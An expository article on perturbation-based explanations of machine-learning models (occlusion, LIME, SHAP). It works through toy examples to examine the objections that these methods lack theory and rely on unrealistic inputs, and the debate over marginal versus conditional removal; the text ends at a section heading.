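# Perturbation-based explanations of machine-learning models: the objections that they lack theory and use unrealistic inputs

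## How occlusion, LIME and SHAP explain a prediction, and the two objections

Perturbation-based methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input. The user alters the input, runs the model again, and attributes the change in the output to whatever changed in the input. The best-known methods are occlusion (2014), LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). People apply them to photographs, text and tables of records, often to decide whether to trust a model. Critics object that the methods lack a sound formal basis and that they run the model on inputs unlike any its developers built it for.

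### Why alter the input

Here, a model is a trained system treated as a function f that turns an input into a number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a horse. The function may contain millions of fitted parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. But the function is easy to run, and anyone who can run it can experiment on it.

Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, describe a case where such an experiment would have helped. A classifier identified horses in a standard photo collection with unusually high precision. Some of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and the classifier had learned to associate the tag with horses. It would miss a horse without the tag, and would label a car as a horse if someone added the tag. Covering the tag and running the classifier again would expose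 the problem, but testing on more photographs from the same collection would not, because the tag appears in those too.

Text classifiers can go wrong in the same way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

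*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind such experiments to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares two cases that are alike except for one factor and attributes any difference in the result to that factor. Ivanovs and colleagues stress the practical advantage that the experimenter needs no access to the inside of the model, so the same procedure works on almost any kind of model.

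An input's features are the parts that get their own scores, such as the columns of a table, the regions of an image or the words of a text. Scoring them is difficult for two reasons. First, most models need every feature to produce an output, so a method can't simply leave one out. It has to put something in its place, which creates an altered input. A fixed replacement, such as zero or a grey patch, is called a baseline. Second, an input with just 20 features has 2²⁰ subsets of features to keep or hide, a little over a million, and a full account of how the output depends on them would be as hard to read as the model. Each method reduces these outputs to one score per feature in a different way.

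### The three procedures

Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the classifier's output, moved the square and repeated. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the sweep, the square moves by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom, and the changes it causes form a heat map. In one photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Written for any kind of feature, the score is

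score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline).

Occlusion takes only d + 1 runs of the model for d features because it never hides two features together. If two columns of a table carry the same information, hiding either one may not change the prediction, so both can score near zero even though the pair matters a great deal.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many features at a time and looks for a simple formula that imitates the model near the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues set out these steps:

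1. Describe the input x by a row of switches, all set to 1. A switch stands for the presence of a word, or for a patch of similar pixels left intact.
2. Draw many random patterns z′ in which some switches are 0.
3. Turn each pattern back into a real input z, by deleting the words or greying out the patches, and record f(z).
4. Give each altered input a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ a width that the user sets. Inputs close to x count for more.
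5. Fit a simple model g, the surrogate, to the recorded outputs, and report its coefficients as the scores.

The fit is a weighted least-squares problem. LIME picks the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered inputs and Ω is a penalty on complexity. For text, the penalty amounts to a cap on the number of words in the explanation. The sum itself measures fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the model's on that set of inputs. A poor fit is a real possibility, and Ribeiro and colleagues said so: if the model bends sharply even close to x, no linear surrogate may be faithful to it. They also pointed out that some behaviour has no expression in switches at all. A model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" reacts to the tone of the whole image, and no list of present and absent patches can convey that.

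SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a team's earnings among its members. It starts from a value function v(S), a rule for what the model's output is taken to be when only the features in the set S are known. Now add the features one at a time, in some order, and note how far v moves when feature i joins. The average of that movement over all possible orders is the Shapley value of feature i:

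φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and v of the empty set, the output when nothing is known.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent, so that the missing values can come from other records regardless of the known values. They also showed that a regression like LIME's, with a particular set of weights, yields the Shapley values, so software can estimate them from a sample of the subsets.

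### One small model, several answers

The model f = x₁·x₂ has only two features and is easy to understand, but occlusion, LIME and SHAP give different explanations of its output at the point (1, 1), where f is 1.

Occlusion with baseline 0 gives each feature a score of 1, because setting either feature to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. The scores add up to 2, twice the output.

A LIME-style fit can use all four combinations of 0 and 1, weighted equally. The outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best linear surrogate is g = −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is off by 0.25 at each point. Each feature scores 0.5.

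For SHAP, suppose the background records contain two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average output is 0.25 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when one is known to be 1, and 1 when both are. A feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, and its SHAP value is the average, 0.375.

It would be easy to conclude that SHAP and LIME disagree here because one uses game theory and the other regression. They don't. Run the Shapley formula with baseline 0 in place of the random background, and a feature adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, which averages to 0.5, the same as the linear fit. The whole gap between 0.5 and 0.375 comes from the replacement. The gap between occlusion's 1 and the linear fit's 0.5 comes from the summary, since both use baseline 0. Crossing the two choices gives six results:

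| Summary of the outputs | Hidden feature set to 0 | Hidden feature drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one feature at a time (occlusion) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal-weight linear fit (LIME-style) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Average over orders (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The two lower rows match only because the example has two features. For the product of three features at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, occlusion gives each feature 1, the equal-weight fit gives 1/4 and the Shapley value gives 1/3.

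LIME normally weights the points unequally. If D is straight-line distance, its formula gives a weight a, below 1, to the points with one hidden feature and a² to the point with both hidden. The score in the two-feature example is then 1/(1 + a). When σ is very large, a is close to 1 and the score is close to 0.5. When σ is very small, a is close to 0 and the score approaches occlusion's. The user's choice of σ can therefore change the explanation from one method's result to another's.

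All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. Removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0. Splitting that output of 1 evenly between the two necessary features gives 0.5 each, and 0.375 is half of the 0.75 by which this case exceeds the average. A bar chart of the scores doesn't show which of these quantities it plots.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues developed a general framework that describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Two of the three researchers had also devised SHAP, which may have influenced their ranking of the Shapley value above other summaries.

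The methods in the table above differ in removal and summary, but occlusion, LIME and SHAP in their usual forms all explain the same behaviour, a prediction. Other methods explain the model's error. The permutation test, a much older tool, replaces the values in one column with values from other records and measures how much the model's error grows over a whole dataset. It removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does, and fills in values from other records, as practical SHAP does. The choice of behaviour matters because a feature can strongly influence a prediction while making it worse.

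Any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing existing parts. They also showed that several summaries can be produced by fitting a linear model to the outputs without a complexity penalty, using different weights for the subsets of features. If only the full input and the inputs with one hidden feature get weight, the coefficients are occlusion's scores. Equal weights for all subsets give the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but averages a feature's contribution over subsets rather than orders. Weights that favour the very small and very large subsets, in the right proportions, give the Shapley value.

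Using the framework, Covert and colleagues also conclude that LIME does not fully remove a categorical feature from a row of a table. Removing a feature should mean that its original value no longer affects the result, but LIME draws the replacement from the other categories, so the replacement still depends on the original.

### The objection about theory

Because the scores depend this much on the three choices, the choices need to be justified. The objection about theory is that nobody has justified them, and that they rest on habit or on theorems that do not establish which choices are right.

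It is easy to find choices in these methods that rest on habit. Nothing in the logic of occlusion favours grey over other colours for covering part of an image. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the choices of LIME's loss, weights and penalty "are made heuristically", and Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, complained that most existing image explanations were heuristic and their meaning unclear. According to *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021), SHAP also relies on heuristics, and it differs from LIME mainly in the ones it uses to make altered inputs and to analyse the model's outputs on them.

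Lundberg and Lee addressed the lack of theory with a theorem. It shows that Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a feature absent from the original input gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises or preserves its contribution in every combination. The mathematics is sound but, as they state, the result holds for a given way of turning switch patterns into inputs. In the two-feature example, 0.5 and 0.375 are both Shapley values, each the unique answer for its own replacement rule. The theorem therefore justifies a row of the table, the method of computing scores, but not a column, the replacement rule. It justifies the row only for someone who wants those three properties. The Banzhaf value drops the requirement that scores add up to the total and instead satisfies a different rule about merging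 two features into one. Covert and colleagues grant that the better property may depend on the use.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They conclude that anyone who publishes scores should also publish the value function, the baseline and the other assumptions behind them. The product example makes that recommendation hard to dispute. But the survey's point does not imply the stronger claim that there is no principled reason to prefer one set of choices to another. That claim needs a separate argument for each choice, starting with whether replacement values should fit the features that are kept (conditional removal) or ignore them (marginal removal).

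### The objection about unrealistic inputs

The second objection to these methods is that many of the altered inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike both the model's training data and the inputs its developers meant it to handle. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) write that the methods generate inputs that differ substantially from the training data, and that models often produce invalid outputs on them. Errors in these outputs carry over into any explanation that adds them up.

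Changing an input can violate Mill's requirement that the two cases differ in only one factor. A grey square over a dog's face removes the face, but it also adds four sharp edges that occur in few ordinary photographs. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) argues that if the output then falls, nobody can tell whether the location of the change or its nature was responsible. When the replacement itself systematically shifts the outputs, researchers call this missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes it as a cause of wrong classifications even on inputs that still contain the relevant features.

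*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unrealistic input, those that are merely rare and those that break a hard constraint. A table row for a sixteen-year-old with a doctorate is rare because two ordinary values form an odd combination, while a row with a negative age is impossible. The two problems call for different remedies. In the paper's experiments on Adult, a table of records about people, altered inputs matched the real records better when they preserved the correlations between columns. However, the generator that produced these correlated inputs still put substantial probability on negative values for quantities that cannot be negative.

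The same paper concedes that using rare or impossible inputs doesn't prove a surrogate is inaccurate, a point critics tend to leave out. A model may behave sensibly on a photograph with a grey patch, and someone testing a model's robustness wants strange inputs. Without further evidence, the objection establishes only a risk. The size of that risk depends on the model, the replacement and the purpose of the explanation, and can only be determined by measurement.

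The product model also shows that the two objections are separate. If x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, all four combinations are common in the data, so no altered input is unrealistic. The scores in the table nevertheless range from 0.375 to 1, so the objection about theory still applies.

Now suppose everyone agrees to use the Shapley value with baseline 0, and that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the real data. Compare f = x₁·x₂ with a second model, h = x₁, which gives the same output as f on every real record. At (1, 1), the method assigns 0.5 to each feature for f, but 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ for h. The attributions differ only because f is 0 and h is 1 at the input (1, 0), which never occurs. That difference is useful to someone who wants to know what the function computes, but not to someone who wants to know what drives the outputs on actual records, since it affects none of them.

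## Choosing between the model's function and its behaviour on real data

Whether two models that agree on every real record should get different explanations depends on how the method fills in missing values. The two main rules are marginal and conditional removal, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which one SHAP should use.

### Two rules for filling in missing values

Split a random record from the data into K, its values for the features in S, and M, its values for all the other features. Let k be the values that the case to be explained has for the features in S. The two value functions are

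marginal: v(S) = E[ f(k, M) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(k, M) | K = k ].

To compute the marginal value, the user takes many random records, overwrites their features in S with those of the case, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs. The conditional value averages only over records that already match the case on S. If the kept feature is an age of sixteen, marginal removal will sometimes pair it with a doctorate, which conditional removal almost never does. In each run, marginal removal takes all the missing values from one record, so they fit each other even if they don't fit the kept features. Sarpong and Commey treat a fixed baseline as the limiting case of marginal removal, in which the missing values always come from the same reference input.

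The two rules agree when the features are independent. For features with separate, countable values, the expectations are sums over every possible set m of missing values:

marginal: v(S) = Σ f(k, m) · p(m)

conditional: v(S) = Σ f(k, m) · p(m | k).

Independence means that p(m | k) = p(m). The two value functions are then equal for every S, and so are any scores computed from them.

The two rules can give different scores when features are correlated, even for a linear model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where the features follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, both rules give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ instead have correlation ρ, the marginal scores stay the same, but the conditional scores become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. This is because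 learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ, so x₂ receives some of the credit for x₃ whenever it is added before x₃. As the correlation approaches 1, the scores for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5, despite their different coefficients.

### Three models that real records cannot tell apart

In the earlier example, the two features are always equal in the data, with half the records at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). A third model, max(x₁, x₂), outputs the larger of the two features. Like x₁ and x₁·x₂, it outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so no test on real records can distinguish the three models. They differ only at the two combinations that never occur. The table gives their outputs at those combinations, followed by the scores of x₁ and x₂ at the input (1, 1).

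| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Occlusion, baseline 0 | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₁·x₂ | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Occlusion hides x₁ by running the model at (0, 1) and x₂ by running it at (1, 0). Each feature's score is 1 minus the output when that feature is hidden. For max(x₁, x₂), both scores are 0, even though the two features together determine the output.

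Both kinds of SHAP start from v of the empty set, which is the average output over real records, 0.5 for each model. When both features are known, v is 1, so the two scores always add up to 0.5. (The product model scored 0.375 per feature in the earlier example because its features were independent there and its average output was 0.25.)

Under marginal removal, knowing that x₁ is 1 leaves x₂ equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model that returns x₁ then always outputs 1, so x₁ adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and x₂ never adds anything. For the product, knowing one feature leaves the average output at 0.5, so a feature adds 0 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second. For the maximum, knowing one feature guarantees an output of 1, so a feature adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. Each feature's average contribution is 0.25 in both the product and the maximum. Marginal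 SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for a model that needs both features to be 1 and a model that needs only one of them to be 1, even though it runs both models on impossible inputs.

Under conditional removal, knowing one feature reveals the other. In all three models, whichever feature is added first contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing. The models therefore get the same scores, including 0.25 for x₂ in a model that does not use it.

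The conditional scores move towards the marginal ones as mismatched records become more common. If 5% of the records are (1, 0) and 5% are (0, 1), with the rest split evenly between the matching pairs, conditional SHAP for the model x₁ gives a score of 0.3 to x₁ and 0.2 to x₂. If half the records are mismatched, the features are independent and the scores equal the marginal ones, 0.5 and 0.

### The causal case for marginal removal

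Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same dataset and the model x₁ to argue that conditional removal is a mistake. They take an explanation to be about a technical system whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish the true attributes of a person or object from the values entered into the program. Even if two attributes always have the same value in the world, someone can still enter 1 for one and 0 for the other.

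On this view, the effect of an input is what happens when someone sets it. Causal inference has a notation for that, Judea Pearl's do-operator, which distinguishes setting a variable from merely observing it. Observing that x₁ is 1 is evidence about x₂, so a change in the expected output may come from either feature. Setting x₁ to 1 leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, and therefore

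E[ output | do(K = k) ] = E[ f(k, M) ],

which is the marginal value function.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal expectation as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation were making it worse. Their narrow causal claim requires no knowledge of how the attributes affect each other in the world and supports no conclusions about those effects. For example, a marginal score for blood pressure describes how the program responds to the blood pressure value, not how a patient would respond to a drug.

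The numerical evidence from Janzing and colleagues adds little to their argument. They used linear models, some with zero or randomly drawn coefficients on simulated data and others fitted to smartphone motion data. They took each feature's correct score to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and marginal SHAP came closer to that score than conditional SHAP did. But for a linear model that product is the marginal SHAP value, so the experiment was almost certain to favour marginal SHAP.

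### The case for conditional removal

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, take the opposite view that two models which behave identically on the data deserve the same explanation. If every real record satisfies x₁ = x₂, a developer can replace x₁ with x₂, or with the average of the two, without changing any prediction on real data. Someone who cares about those predictions then has little reason to care which feature the formula uses. Conditional scores measure how much the output depends on the information in a feature, and here x₂ carries the same information as x₁. Frye and colleagues also warn that marginal scores can make a biased model look harmless because these scores depend on unrealistic inputs.

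They also object that marginal removal runs the model on inputs unlike its training data, where its outputs may be erratic, a problem they call "garbage-in-garbage-out". Their best experiment tests this on outlier detection. Each of 10,000 synthetic records held 20 noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five readings came from the opposite bit. An isolation forest, an outlier detector built from decision trees, classified every record correctly. A correct explanation of a detected outlier should give its five highest scores to those five readings. Marginal scores failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional scores failed much less often.

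The experiment is good evidence against marginal scores for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the forest is faulty. A record that takes some readings from a "0" case and others from a "1" case is an outlier, and the forest may be right to flag it. Marginal scores do poorly here because marginal removal compares the real outlier with many artificial ones.

If the model predicts class probabilities perfectly, the conditional v(S) equals the true probability of the class given the features in S, so the conditional scores describe how well each feature predicts the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data, using ten yes-or-no answers about drug use to predict whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional scores of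 a single forest that used all ten answers. The conditional scores are therefore useful for studying drug use, but they may be less useful for understanding how that single forest works, because they match values computed from other forests.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, reach the same conclusion on statistical grounds. They want v(S) to be the best guess at the prediction when only S is known, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest mean squared error. According to Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Covert and colleagues add that only the conditional rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. These are good reasons to use the conditional expectation if v(S) is meant to represent what someone who knows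 only S should expect, but Janzing and colleagues deny that it is.

In simulations with three features, Aas and colleagues found that standard SHAP worked well when the features were independent but was less accurate than all their conditional estimators at higher correlations. They measured error as the distance from the true conditional Shapley values, so, like Janzing and colleagues in their experiments, they judged methods against the quantity they already favoured. Such tests show how accurately software computes a chosen quantity, but they can't determine which quantity to choose.

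### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues think each camp is right, but for different tasks. An explanation can be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they ran one experiment for each.

The first experiment used records from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by score and then set up to ten of them, one at a time, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen because the model's log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal score.

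The second experiment is more informative because the right answer doesn't depend on either formula. Chen and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional scores also give credit to genes that the Lasso ignored.

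They then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. Marginal scores for this model worked about as well as conditional scores for the Lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. A scientist looking for relevant genes may therefore gain more from choosing a suitable model than from choosing a removal rule.

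Giving credit to a feature the model does not use can be useful. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was not, because BMI correlates with the features in the model. If a lender left out a feature that the law forbids it to use, a nonzero conditional score for that feature would be a warning that the model may be relying on substitutes for it. The researchers concede that a simple analysis of correlations could give the same warning. Including BMI among the features to be scored also lowered the other features' conditional scores, so these scores depend on the user's choice of features as well as on the model.

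Choosing between marginal and conditional removal by purpose is easier to defend than claiming that either is right in general, but it does not cover every question. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know what would happen if she earned more. Her savings and debts would probably change along with her income. Marginal removal does not account for those changes, and conditional removal relies on correlations across all applicants, which may not reflect what a raise would do for her. Answering her question requires a causal model of applicants' finances as well as the lender's model.

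In practice, people often use whichever removal method their software implements. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that marginal removal dominates recent research and that the most widely used packages use it. Readers who know SHAP from its original definition may therefore mistake marginal scores for conditional ones.

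One way to avoid the choice is to score correlated features together, as Aas and colleagues propose. If x₁ and x₂ count as a single feature in the three-model example, its score is 0.5 for every model under both rules, because all the altered inputs are real records. The explanation no longer divides credit between x₁ and x₂, but the data could not support that division anyway.

### Estimating conditional values

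Marginal values require only background records and runs of the model. Conditional values require the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones for every subset of features, and nobody knows these distributions for real data. A table with eight features has 254 subsets, excluding the empty and full sets. Olsen and colleagues sort estimators of conditional values into six classes. Four sample the missing values and run the model on the completed records, and two use regression.

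The simplest sampling method assumes that the features are independent, which makes it equivalent to marginal removal. A second method, from Aas and colleagues, takes the missing values from training records that resemble the case on the kept features, giving more weight to closer records. The user sets a width that controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small width makes the estimate noisy because it relies on a few records, while a large one includes records that don't match the case and moves the result towards the marginal value. When there are many features to match, hardly any records are close, so in their ten-feature tests Aas and colleagues used this method only when conditioning on three features or fewer. For larger sets, they used a formula based on the normal distribution.

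That formula belongs to a third class, which assumes that the data follow a known type of distribution. Olsen and colleagues found these estimators the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right, but it often isn't. When Olsen and Christensen replaced normally distributed features with skewed ones in a later simulation (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026), these estimators became notably less accurate. The fourth class trains a flexible model, such as a neural network, to generate plausible missing values.

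Sampling errors reintroduce the impossible inputs. Suppose a sampler makes the two features in the three-model example differ 10% of the time, when in the real data they never do. It will sometimes run the models at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model x₁ will get scores of 0.3 and 0.2 while the product and the maximum keep 0.25 and 0.25. Conditional removal was meant to give all three models the same explanation, and with this sampler it no longer does.

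Regression avoids this because the original model never receives an altered input. Of all predictions of the model's output from the kept features, the conditional expectation has the lowest mean squared error. So the user can run the model on real records only, fit a second model that predicts those outputs from the features in S, and use its prediction for the case as v(S). Since x₁, x₁·x₂ and max(x₁, x₂) produce identical outputs on real records, they supply identical data for the regression and get identical scores, even if the regression is inaccurate.

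Frye and colleagues compared the approaches by how well each predicted a model's output from part of a real record. On the drug survey, the mean squared error was 0.0634 for marginal removal, 0.0536 for a generative network and 0.0441 for regression, and the lowest possible error was 0.0436. On abalone measurements, the errors were 0.0647, 0.0293 and 0.0200, in the same order. Regression also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generative network. However, the user must fit a new regression for each model, while one generative network can serve every model trained on the same data. Anyone who publishes conditional scores can also publish this error, because computing it takes only real records and the model's outputs on them.

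Fitting a separate regression for each subset usually gives the best accuracy but takes a long time. Olsen and Christensen reduced the time by using TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new table as context and makes predictions without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests, and in the rest it came close to the best method in a fraction of the running time. They tested only tables small enough for them to compute every subset, so the results provide little evidence about images or long texts.

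### Staying inside the data

Two of the three researchers who had made the causal case for marginal removal later looked for a way to keep its causal meaning without the unrealistic inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, choose a region Z that contains the real data and define

v(S) = E[ f(k, M) | (k, M) lies in Z ],

where M still comes from other records regardless of k. In effect, the user fills in the missing values as in marginal removal, discards every altered input outside Z, and averages the outputs for the rest. Z can be the region where the data are denser than some threshold, the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, or whatever a trained classifier accepts as realistic.

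The method guarantees that if two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their value functions also differ by at most δ. Marginal and conditional removal do not guarantee this for a region that excludes even a little of the data, because both can give weight to inputs outside the region, where the models may differ by any amount.

In a simulation with two features whose correlation was 0.85, Taufiq and colleagues explained the function x₁ at 500 points. Conditional SHAP ranked x₂, which the function doesn't use, first at more than 30% of the points. The restricted method did so at 4%, and marginal SHAP at none. The restricted method is certain to give an unused feature a score of zero only if Z is a box, meaning that the allowed values of each feature don't depend on the values of the others. The records (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't form a box. Changing one value in either record produces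 a record outside Z, which the method discards, so both features get 0.25 in all three example models, as under conditional removal.

The choice of Z can also change the scores. In the earlier data, each mismatched pair makes up 5% of the records. For the model x₁, a density threshold just below 5% keeps all four combinations and gives scores of 0.5 and 0. A threshold just above 5% discards the mismatched pairs and gives 0.25 and 0.25. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy, and note that accuracy suffers most when the data fill only a thin part of the input space. Marginal removal also produces the most unrealistic inputs on such data.

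In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (November 2025), Li and Ting propose a definition of valid explanations that rules out unrealistic inputs. They count a feature score as valid only if the distribution of the data supports it, and they require a method to build its explanation from an unmodified dataset. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP fail this requirement because they create synthetic inputs, but Shapley values computed by retraining the classifier on every subset of features meet it.

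Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, also passes. For each feature, it estimates how common the case's value is among the records that the model puts in the same class as the case, and subtracts how common it is among all other records. If we use simple frequencies instead of their smoothed densities, both features score 1 at (1, 1) for all three example models, because the value 1 appears in every record with output 1 and in no record with output 0. DFAX needs only the records and the stored predictions, so it works even when the user can no longer run the model, but it cannot distinguish models that agree on those records.

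Li and Ting's definition doesn't settle the dispute, because it applies when the goal is to understand the model's logic "on its operational data distribution". They accept that LIME and SHAP have a different goal, understanding the model across the whole input space, but dismiss that goal as having limited practical use. They offer little support for that judgement, and an engineer testing a model's robustness would disagree. It is also odd that retraining meets the definition, since it explains a prediction using many classifiers other than the one that made it.

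An explanation can stay within the data and still be poor. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips and the model outputs 1 when they differ. All four possible inputs are common. At (1, 0), the value x₁ = 1 appears in half of the records with output 1 and half of those with output 0, so DFAX gives x₁ a score of 0. It gives x₂ a score of 0 for the same reason. Yet changing either feature would reverse the output. Marginal and conditional SHAP both give each feature a score of 0.25.

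### What readers expect an explanation to report

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, ask what is wrong with using a model's output on a strange input. They consider the complaint that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. They reply that this ambiguity does not arise for a single trained model, since replacing the features changed its output. A model trained on data that made the altered input familiar would be a different model. In the three-model example, the model x₁ outputs 1 at (1, 0), which is as much a fact about the model as its output at (1, 1).

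The reply correctly shows that distribution shift is not an objection by itself, but it leaves some ambiguity. A user may still want to know whether the output changed because of a grey square's edges or because of the content it hides. Trying several replacements can help the user find out without needing a second model.

Hase and colleagues consider the real objection to be that explanations of this kind are "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect a feature's score to reflect what the model has learned from data. But on inputs unlike anything in the training data, the model's output depends heavily on the random seed, which sets its initial parameters and the order of its training examples, and on tendencies the designers built in.

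Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the user replaces the word with a mask token, a special symbol for a missing word. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token alone. The mask token never appears in the sentiment training data, so those data don't determine the model's output for it, even though that output affects every score.

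For example, a training algorithm that sees only (0, 0) with output 0 and (1, 1) with output 1 has no evidence for choosing between the three models x₁, the product and the maximum. The choice will depend on the seed and the design of the model. Marginal SHAP will then give x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.5 and 0 if the model is x₁, or 0.25 each if it is the product or the maximum. The score of 0 does not mean that the model learned to disregard x₂, since the data gave it no reason to prefer x₁.

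The argument's force depends on what readers expect and how much the seed matters in a given case. Hase and colleagues base their claim about readers' expectations on reasoning about a typical person who has heard the standard description of feature importance, not on a survey. The claim is plausible, though they allow that different groups may read the scores differently. Seeds also affect outputs on ordinary inputs, and a model may apply what it has learned to moderately strange ones. A developer can measure the seed's effect by training the model several times with different seeds and comparing the explanations. If the scores barely change, the objection has little force for that model and that replacement. Hase and colleagues prefer to remove the cause by including altered inputs in the training.

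Another objection to conditional removal is that readers are likely to misinterpret its scores. Most people who see a score of 0.25 for x₂ will assume that the model uses x₂, but a model that simply outputs x₁ does not. Conditional scores in this example don't reflect accidents of training, but they do reflect correlations in the data, which many readers will mistake for a description of the model.

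Users sometimes need to know how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, even if that behaviour is an accident of training. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are alarms from two sensors that always agreed while the developers collected their data, and that one sensor then fails and reads 0. The models x₁, x₁·x₂ and max(x₁, x₂) will no longer all respond the same way to an emergency, so an engineer should find out beforehand which one she has. Conditional SHAP can't distinguish the three, and marginal SHAP can't distinguish x₁·x₂, which needs both alarms, from max(x₁, x₂), which needs only one. She would do better to run the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and look at the outputs.

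## Hiding part of an image

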